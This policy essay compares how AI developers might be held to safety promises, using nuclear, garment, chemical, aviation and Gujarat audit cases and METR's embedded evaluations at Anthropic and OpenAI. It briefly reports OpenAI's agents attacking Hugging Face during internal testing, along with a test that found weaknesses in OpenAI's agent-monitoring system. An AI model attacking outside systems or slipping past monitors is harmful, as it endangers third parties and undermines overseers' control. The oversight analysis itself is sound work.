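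The comparison is also imperfect because the two programs were not independent. When the Accord forced a shared factory to install an alarm, the Alliance could count the same alarm in its own figures. Without the Accord, the Alliance might have achieved less, or its members might never have formed it.

Donaghey and Reinecke (2018) concluded in *When Industrial Democracy Meets Corporate Social Responsibility* that company-led schemes can solve problems in the short run, but that lasting governance has to involve workers. What happened next supports their conclusion. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, while more than 140 brands signed a three-year extension of the Accord. Later binding agreements continued the work in Bangladesh and extended it to Pakistan. The International Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2024) also covers inspections, training and workers' complaints in Pakistan.

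The Accord still needed the host government's consent. Bangladesh's government and factory owners came to oppose it, and in 2018 a Bangladeshi court ordered the Accord's local office to stop work. After long negotiations, the office handed its inspections to a new local council in June 2020. The brands' obligations continued until 31 August 2021, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *Binding Safety Accords Transform Death Traps into Safe Factories*.

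### How far the Accord carries over to AI

A contract of this kind could solve the problem of standing. A person worried about a dangerous model usually has no right to sue its developer, but the developer could sign a contract that gives an outside organisation that right. OpenAI's contract with its nonprofit is a step in this direction, although the nonprofit owns about a quarter of the business and shares most of its directors with it. The unions, by contrast, had no stake in the brands' profits, and they had full-time staff, lawyers and members who worked in the buildings. No comparable organisation represents the people whom an AI catastrophe would harm.

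The brands' promise also differed from the one a developer would have to make. The brands were the factories' customers, and the factories bore much of the cost of the repairs, whereas a developer that agreed to hold back unsafe models would bear the cost itself. The closest equivalent in AI would be an agreement among the developers' suppliers and largest customers, such as cloud companies, to do business only with developers that passed inspection. Such an agreement could be powerful, because developers depend on rented computing. But Amazon and Google both rent out computing and own large stakes in Anthropic, and Google also develops its own models, so they would be policing their own investments and competitors.

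Breaches of the Accord were easy to identify. Anyone can see whether a fire door is missing, engineers have calculated the strength of concrete columns for more than a century, and Bangladesh already had a building code. The Accord's public reports included a section on factories behind schedule. An arbitrator could compare the deadline with the state of the building. If an AI developer had promised "adequate safeguards against misuse", the arbitrator would first have to decide what "adequate" meant, and the two sides could bring experts who disagreed with each other.

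The brands also signed the Accord while the Rana Plaza deaths were still in the news. Reinecke and Donaghey, who have followed it since 2013, doubt that the model would work without a disaster to prompt it (*What can we make of transnational industrial democracy*, The Loop). The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to lawsuits and new bills, but no AI company responded by giving outsiders a contractual right to enforce its safety plan.

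### Chemicals: Responsible Care

The chemical industry's programme also followed a disaster, the 1984 leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started Responsible Care and required all of its roughly 180 members to take part.

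Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no level of performance. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and left the amount to each company. As King and Lenox point out, a firm could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed themselves once a year and sent in the results, signed by the chief executive. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of their study the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

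King and Lenox tested whether this gentle approach worked, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including years before the programme began. Between 130 and 160 of these companies were members, and they owned about a third of the plants.

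A pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so the researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They took the weights from the size of spill that companies had to report to the government. A chemical with a one-pound limit counted 5,000 times as heavily as one with a 5,000-pound limit. They then calculated a score for each plant:

relative emissions = the plant's weighted emissions − the emissions expected of a plant of that size, in that sector and year.

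A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more. King and Lenox could then compare how quickly members and non-members improved, adjusting for factors such as company size and how well known the company was.

They found that members were dirtier than other companies in the same sectors and improved more slowly. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so an association that reported only its members' progress could have presented the programme as a success. But after 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at much the same pace.

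The evidence that the programme made members worse is weak. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. It is safer to conclude only that King and Lenox found no sign that membership sped up improvement.

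King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen". Clean and dirty companies were both members, so outsiders found it harder to tell them apart and may have turned their attention to non-members. The association was also trying to protect the industry's reputation, and could do so by changing public opinion without reducing emissions. AI developers face a similar temptation, because even the signatory of the White House accord with the worst safeguards of the six can say that it has signed.

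Later findings are more mixed. In two 2013 studies using data up to about 2001, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants, but cut the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds. An explosion is expensive for the company that suffers it, whereas steady pollution mostly harms other people. If both estimates are right, the programme helped members do what was already in their interest.

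The association did respond to criticism. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that by 2002 it had replaced the codes with a management system and required outside verification of a new security programme (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, members needed outside auditors to certify their management systems. The trade journalist Basta called the programme's evolution "remarkable". King argued in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes need impartial checks on compliance and either pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation.

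There is much less evidence on whether certification reduced pollution. Certification covers how a company manages its plants, and a company with a well-documented system can still have high emissions. The audits under the White House accord have the same weakness.

### Boeing: a regulator that relied on the company

Aviation has had compulsory safety rules for decades. No manufacturer can sell an airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved the design. But the FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' own employees to approve work on its behalf. It expanded this system in 2005.

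*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the system failed. Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus and wanted airlines to be able to switch to the 737 MAX without expensive pilot training. It added software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Most pilots did not know the software was there.

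In one simulator test of the 737 MAX, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing did not give this result to the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia the following March, killing 346 people in all.

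The employees who acted for the FAA were still on Boeing's payroll. In a company survey in November 2016, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure". Some had raised important safety concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them to the FAA, because no rule required them to. FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested afterwards that the approval had complied with the regulations. If so, the regulations were inadequate, as the committee's staff concluded.

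Boeing had already shown that a small penalty would not change its behavior. In 2015 it settled 13 FAA investigations by paying $12 million and promising to improve its quality controls. It would owe up to $24 million more if it fell short. Its gross profits from 2010 to 2015 exceeded $80 billion. The Washington Post reported that by June 2019 Boeing had missed some of its obligations and the FAA had not collected any of the additional money.

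The FAA's power to stop flights hurt Boeing much more. The agency grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, after most other countries had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months. By January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost at more than $18 billion. The FAA had failed to prevent the crashes, but it could ground the aircraft until Boeing fixed it, and no lawsuit could have done that as quickly.

### Boeing's agreement with prosecutors

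In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed to put the case on hold for three years and then drop it if Boeing kept certain promises, above all to run an effective programme for preventing and detecting fraud. Most of the roughly $2.5 billion Boeing agreed to pay was compensation, with $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million.

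The Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) puts Boeing's gain from the fraud at exactly the amount of the penalty. A penalty equal to the gain deters a company only if the company is certain to be caught, and the compensation depended on two aircraft crashing. Prosecutors also decided against appointing an outside monitor, so they relied heavily on Boeing's own reports of its progress.

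On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department was due to end, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in mid-air. Workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four retaining bolts, and Boeing could find no record of the removal. In May, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement.

The Justice Department based its finding that Boeing had broken the deal more on problems in the factory than on the missing panel. Boeing had recognised in its own assessments that doing assembly jobs out of order could produce unsafe aircraft, but senior executives prioritised keeping the production line moving over reducing the practice. Staff had filed hundreds of internal reports about problems with the stamps that certify finished work. The department accepted that Boeing had taken "considerable steps"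 to improve its compliance programme but found that it had not extended the programme far enough into manufacturing. Boeing replied that it had honoured the terms, according to MPR News' *DOJ says Boeing broke deal that avoided prosecution* (2024).

Prosecutors could declare a breach of the agreement up to six months after it ended. If the panel had held until that summer, prosecutors might well have dropped the charge as planned, even though the factory would have had the same problems.

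The finding of a breach exposed Boeing to prosecution, and in July 2024 it agreed to plead guilty. Under the deal, it would have paid another $243.6 million, spent at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accepted an independent monitor chosen by the government. The Justice Department's official timeline, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, records that the judge rejected the deal that December, partly over the role of diversity policy in choosing the monitor. Fortune (2025) reported that the delay helped Boeing. The guilty plea was dropped after a change of president and six months of renegotiation.

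In its place, prosecutors agreed in May 2025 to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion. Fortune noted that Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant, whereas the government would have picked a monitor under the earlier deal. The judge dismissed the case in November.

The victims' families tried to stop the dismissal of Boeing's criminal case but could enforce almost none of their rights. A court had already ruled that prosecutors broke the law in 2021 by negotiating an agreement with Boeing without consulting the families. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit called their challenge premature. In March 2026 it held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had ended it, and that the court had no power to review the dismissal. The families' lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch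 to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court had first treated their challenge as too early and then as too late. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

Shareholders had more success at first. In 2021 a Delaware court let them sue Boeing's directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. But Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports that the same court dismissed a later suit over the panel. By then the board could cite safety committees and reports that it had lacked before the crashes.

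### What separates the cases

The table puts the six questions to INPO, the Accord, Responsible Care as it was in the 1990s, and Boeing's 2021 agreement.

| | INPO | Bangladesh Accord | Responsible Care | Boeing's 2021 agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What was the promise? | Meet INPO's operating standards | Repair listed hazards by set dates | Adopt management practices and set one's own targets | Run an effective anti-fraud programme |
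| Who could enforce it? | INPO by persuasion, the NRC by law | Unions, through arbitration | The trade association | Prosecutors |
| Who would find a breach? | Visiting inspectors, in confidence | Independent inspectors, in public | Mainly the company | Mainly Boeing |
| What did a breach cost? | Embarrassment, higher premiums and possibly a shutdown | Lost orders for a factory, a settlement for a brand | Very little | A second deal with prosecutors |
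| Who could change it? | The utilities, but not the NRC's rules behind it | Brands and unions together | The trade association | Boeing and prosecutors together |
| Did it bind competitors? | Yes, all US nuclear operators | Only those that signed | Only association members | No |

INPO and the Accord worked better than the other two, and in both an outsider could impose a real loss. But a power to punish helps only if someone is willing to use it. The Justice Department had more power over Boeing than any union had over a clothing brand, but Boeing was also the country's only maker of large airliners, a major employer and a defence contractor. After finding a breach, the department negotiated with Boeing twice more. As AI developers become more important to the economy, they may become just as hard to punish.

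The inspectors' interests also differed. An engineer on loan to INPO came from a utility that would suffer if the inspected plant had an accident. The Accord's engineers did not work for the factories or for individual brands. The careers of Boeing's authorised employees depended on the company whose work they were approving. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders". Boeing's case shows why they need to be both informed and outsiders, since its authorised employees worked for the company and it had left many FAA officials uninformed.

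Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions is essential. The two successes also had precise standards, and both followed accidents that badly frightened the companies involved. But Responsible Care followed Bhopal, a far deadlier disaster than Three Mile Island, so fear alone does not seem enough.

### How AI differs

The small number of frontier developers is an advantage. Only six companies signed the White House accord, compared with INPO's 27 members, so their chief executives could easily meet and compare results. The companies also depend on each other to some extent, since a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring stricter rules for them all.

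But nuclear utilities did not compete the way AI developers do. Most had a local monopoly and could recover approved costs from their customers, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose business to a careless one in another state. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute similar to INPO for offshore drilling, but warned that oil companies compete with one another and guard their technology. AI developers are more like the oil companies. They would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers spend two weeks watching them train a model, and competition law may limit how far they can punish one another through a trade body.

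AI also changes much faster. INPO can visit a plant every two years because the plant will still have the same reactor. The Accord's factories took five years to fix 85% of their original problems, but the buildings stayed largely the same. A frontier developer may release several models in a year, so an inspector's report could describe a system the company has already replaced. Inspecting the company's procedures would partly avoid this problem, but Responsible Care and Boeing both had procedures that looked better than their results.

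The lack of an agreed measure of safety may be the hardest difference to overcome. Reactor operators can count unplanned shutdowns, and engineers can test a column. AI developers have no measure as clear, as Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests showed. Federal law required every large plant to report how many pounds of each chemical it emitted. Without those reports, King and Lenox could not have discovered that Responsible Care's members were lagging, and they noted that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. No law yet makes AI developers publish comparable figures, so outsiders would have no reliable way to find out if the members of an AI safety scheme were falling behind everyone else.

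## Choosing outside auditors and protecting their independence

Without such figures, a breach of an AI developer's safety promise usually comes to light only if the company admits it, an employee reveals it or a victim notices. This weakens even a duty with a heavy penalty. In the hypothetical example of an early release worth $500 million, the threat of a month's halt to sales just offset the gain when the chance of detection was 50%. If that chance is 10%, the expected cost of the halt falls to $100 million, and the company still expects to gain $400 million.

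Outside auditors can make detection more likely if they are able to find problems and willing to report them. Both conditions depend on how the audit works.

### Decisions that shape an audit

Companies usually choose their own auditors. A company can pick one known for leniency and replace one that finds too many problems, so an auditor that wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient. A public body or an insurer could choose the auditor instead, or auditors could be assigned by lottery.

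Payment creates a similar problem. In 2000 Enron, the energy company that collapsed the following year, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. A harsh audit would have put both sums at risk. An auditor that takes no fee may still depend on the company for access, computing power or future jobs for the auditor's own staff.

To judge risks inside a company, an auditor needs access to its unreleased models and test records, and needs to talk to its staff. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so an auditor who examined only released products could easily have missed the danger.

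The auditor also needs a standard. Financial auditors apply accounting rules that their clients did not write, whereas an auditor under the White House accord checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended. If the auditor instead uses its own judgement of what is safe, the company can dismiss a bad result as one organisation's opinion.

If only the company receives the auditor's report, investors and officials learn nothing from it. But publishing a full report on a model's dangerous abilities might help someone use them. One compromise is to let the company remove sensitive passages, but allow the auditor to disclose that the company removed them and whether the report's conclusions depended on them.

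Finally, a bad finding has to have consequences. INPO's inspectors correctly identified problems at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in 1984, but its management changed only after the regulator closed the plant. A contract could require the company to fix a problem before release, or at least to respond to the auditor publicly.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the first two decisions comes from factories in India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution. The system had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for filing false reports.

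Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found signs that many audits were fake. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper sampling and analysis at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator to place about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, in a reformed system for two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund began paying auditors by accuracy, with 52,500 rupees per audit for those whose readings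 came closest to the engineers' and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

Towards the end, the engineers also checked a sample of plants in the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under both systems.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pollution readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
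| Engineers' dust readings that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range in which a plant appears to comply without looking suspiciously clean. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the remaining cluster of readings just below the limit suggests that some auditors were still cheating.

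Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants in the reformed system. Their incentives therefore explain the result better than differences in how honest the auditors were.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

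The worst polluters were the plants that cleaned up, probably because honest audits put them at the greatest risk of being closed or losing their utilities. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package and cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but this comparison was not randomised. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system account for part of the average fall in pollution. Limiting the most extreme readings shrinks the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They tentatively put the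 cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

### What carries over to AI

When AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, they create the same conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's audits. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. This would be fairly easy to change in AI because there are so few developers. The six signatories of the White House accord could pay into a common fund, and an independent board could use it to hire auditors for all of them.

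Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can evaluate a frontier developer, whereas 42 audit firms were working in the experiment's two regions in its first year. An evaluator may also need weeks to learn how a company trains and tests its models, and a yearly lottery would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex audits.

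Back-checks work only if the original test can be repeated. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests that one of them is careless or lying. But two teams judging whether a model might deceive its developer could honestly disagree, so back-checks would suit narrower tests, such as measuring how often a model answers a set of forbidden requests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar view from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

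The main difference is that Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that enforced legal limits and could have a plant's electricity cut off. Even there, industry had gone to court to abolish the audits, complaining that the regulator did not follow up on them. The experiment shows that auditors with better incentives tell the truth more often. It provides no evidence that companies change their behaviour when nobody can punish the violations auditors find, so it supports audits more as a complement to regulation than as a substitute.

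### Three arrangements at the end of 2026

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has more access to frontier developers than any other evaluator. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need fees from the companies it assesses.

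On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that authorities station inside large banks. The comparison fits the METR staff's daily work better than their powers, since bank examiners represent an authority that can issue orders.

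Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. It uses both METR and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. METR meets this test more clearly, because Accenture has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to sell services based on Anthropic's models.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares these arrangements with the audits that the six companies promised under the White House accord.

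| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Auditors under the accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses them? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| What is the scope? | Risk assessment, with access like an employee's | A scope agreed with each assessor | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
| What can the company redact? | Sensitive non-public information, though METR can disclose that it was asked to redact | Confidential information | The accord does not call for a public report |
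| Who can publish? | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors, though OpenAI can request a delay | Nobody has to; findings go to a committee of the board |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. This goes well beyond the accord, which a company could satisfy with a confidential audit. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. At OpenAI, the length of the delay the company may request matters a great deal, because a warning that appears after a model's release cannot influence the decision to release it.

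No law yet requires Anthropic or OpenAI to give evaluators this much access. The arrangements are useful for checking the companies' other promises, but the promise to keep the evaluators is itself largely voluntary.

### What METR learned at Anthropic and what it could not publish

METR's first major report under this kind of access was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI helps to build better AI, dangerous abilities may arrive sooner and leave less time for safety work. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, beginning before the October announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

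METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

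The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and did not credit METR, so the review may not have prompted the change. But without the private report, an outsider could not have known how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold.

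METR had already challenged Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research and said it expected the company to revise the public version (METR, 2026).

The public could check much less of the November assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The evidence METR could publish leaves room for doubt. Scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers.

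Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is a reasonable safety argument, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could intensify the race. But a company protecting its commercial secrets would say the same thing, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted text is a safety risk and how much is only commercially sensitive. METR could disclose that text was redacted and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. Trusting METR as well as Anthropic is better than trusting Anthropic alone, but readers still cannot verify the central conclusion.

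Redaction had mattered less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions noted in the text. The November assessment, by contrast, dealt with the speed of research, which is among a developer's most valuable secrets. A right to redact may therefore have little effect until an evaluator examines something that competitors would like to know.

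An evaluator who sees the unredacted text can partly check a company's redactions. METR (2026) did this in March when it reviewed another Anthropic report and judged the redactions against four criteria. Readers still can't see the missing evidence, but such a review makes an unjustified redaction more embarrassing for the company.

Anthropic also narrowed the November assessment while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached a conclusion. The result would have helped outsiders judge whether the company's use of computing power matched its stated priorities.

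METR disclosed two pressures on its own independence. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Gujarat's auditors had to please the plants to keep earning fees. METR takes no fees, but it can only do this work if developers give it access.

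### Whether staff can speak to evaluators

Documents rarely contain everything an evaluator needs to know, so it also matters whether employees can speak freely. This became an urgent question in October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI's early statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October the company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out.

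*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) also reports the researchers' account, which differs from the company's. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

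These accounts are partly compatible, because a company can authorise an employee to talk to an evaluator but forbid the employee to share a particular document. Chan noted that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons for the dismissals, and Korbak said he had received no further details. Without knowing what the researchers shared and which rule it broke, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI treated them fairly.

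Even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder, because employees who are unsure what the rules allow will probably say less than they could. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) also treats the case as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators.

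OpenAI kept working with METR. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, carried out the test and found several new weaknesses. METR was also among the assessors that OpenAI announced in November. The company was evidently willing to give evaluators access, but that does not show how freely its employees can answer their questions.

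Developers have good reasons to control what information they share with outside auditors, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. In August METR reported two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed its systems. METR believed that they had reached no sensitive information.

The audit contract could protect both the company's secrets and its staff. It could specify which subjects employees may discuss, require the evaluator to keep the answers confidential, and forbid the company from punishing employees for honest answers given through the agreed channel. Someone other than the employee's manager could decide disputed cases. The law offers limited help, because SB 53 protects certain employees when they report to officials or to responsible people inside the company, and a private evaluator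 is neither.

### What an independent auditor still cannot do

Even an honest, securely funded auditor cannot force a company to give it access. When Anthropic dropped the check on its computing, METR could report that but could not demand the data. A contract could give an auditor stronger rights, as the Bangladesh Accord did for factory inspectors, but the company has to sign it. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. Auditors can test released models this way, but they cannot examine what happens inside the company.

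An auditor also cannot decide how much risk the public should accept. METR can estimate the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe and agree with Anthropic that the chance is low. Whether it is low enough depends on what people stand to gain from the model and who would be hurt if the estimate were wrong. Technical skill does not entitle METR to make that choice for everyone else. Gujarat's auditors had an easier task because the law had already set the limits and they only had to measure the pollution.

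An auditor cannot stop a release unless the developer has signed a contract that makes release conditional on the auditor's approval. Even then, the developer would probably choose the auditor, and an auditor that blocked a profitable model might not get another contract. Without such a clause, an auditor has to rely on publicity, which may persuade customers, investors or an official with the power to act. If METR had concluded in November that Anthropic's next model was too dangerous to release, it could have published that conclusion, but Anthropic could still have released the model.

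## Deciding what needs a public regulator

A legislature can give a public regulator the power to keep a dangerous model off the market, and several other powers that charters, contracts, lawsuits and private audits provide only in part.

A regulator can set one binding standard for every company in the market before anyone gets hurt. A court hearing a negligence claim decides after the accident what the developer should have done, and under SB 53 each developer writes its own standard. A regulator can also demand information routinely, whereas California's attorney general needs some reason to suspect a breach. A regulator can send its own inspectors and stop a release.

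Some existing arrangements supply one or two of these powers. But Anthropic could end METR's access, auditors in Illinois will largely apply each company's own plan, and a judge can order a company to stop only after someone sues.

Not every public body has these powers either. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the government, but only when developers cooperate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates it "failing" on the power to correct developers, because it cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a release. By contrast, America's aviation regulator had ample legal power over Boeing but left too much of the checking to the company.

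### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would speed up medical research enough to save 2,000 lives a year. It would also create a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills ten million people, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. On average the model would save more people than it kills, so the company wants to release it.

A good evaluator could estimate these figures, but the figures do not settle the question. The disaster would kill many people who had gained nothing from the model. A society might also refuse to risk ten million deaths at once for medical advances it could get more slowly by other means. People who agree on every number can still disagree about whether to take the risk, and those exposed to it have a claim to a say in the decision.

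Basu noted that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who dislikes that risk can at least refuse to invest, but someone who owns no shares and has never used an Anthropic model faces the same danger and has no such choice.

*We need to democratize AI*, by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas, raised the question of who has authority over such decisions just after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman in 2023. Landemore and Tasioulas took no position on whether Altman deserved dismissal, but argued that the board gave way so easily partly because it lacked legitimacy, meaning the authority to issue binding orders. Four people had made a decision that affected everyone and explained it only vaguely. Landemore and Tasioulas think any organisation needs at least "deliberative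 accountability", which requires decision-makers to give reasons.

Legitimacy only partly explains the board's defeat. Staff had shares to sell and job offers from Microsoft, so better reasons from the board might not have changed their minds. A regulator's order would have been harder to escape, because the same rule would have applied at Microsoft.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* turns ideas like these into two tests of whether an arrangement is legitimate. First, the arrangement must give the people it binds public reasons that they could reasonably accept. Second, it must satisfy the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of "non-domination", which means that nobody should hold an unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives. Affected people therefore need a practical way to challenge and overturn decisions. The paper finds that developers' voluntary commitments fail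 both tests because the developers define the risks, choose the criteria and interpret the results. An outside auditor can improve the interpretation, but this alone does not give the public a way to contest it.

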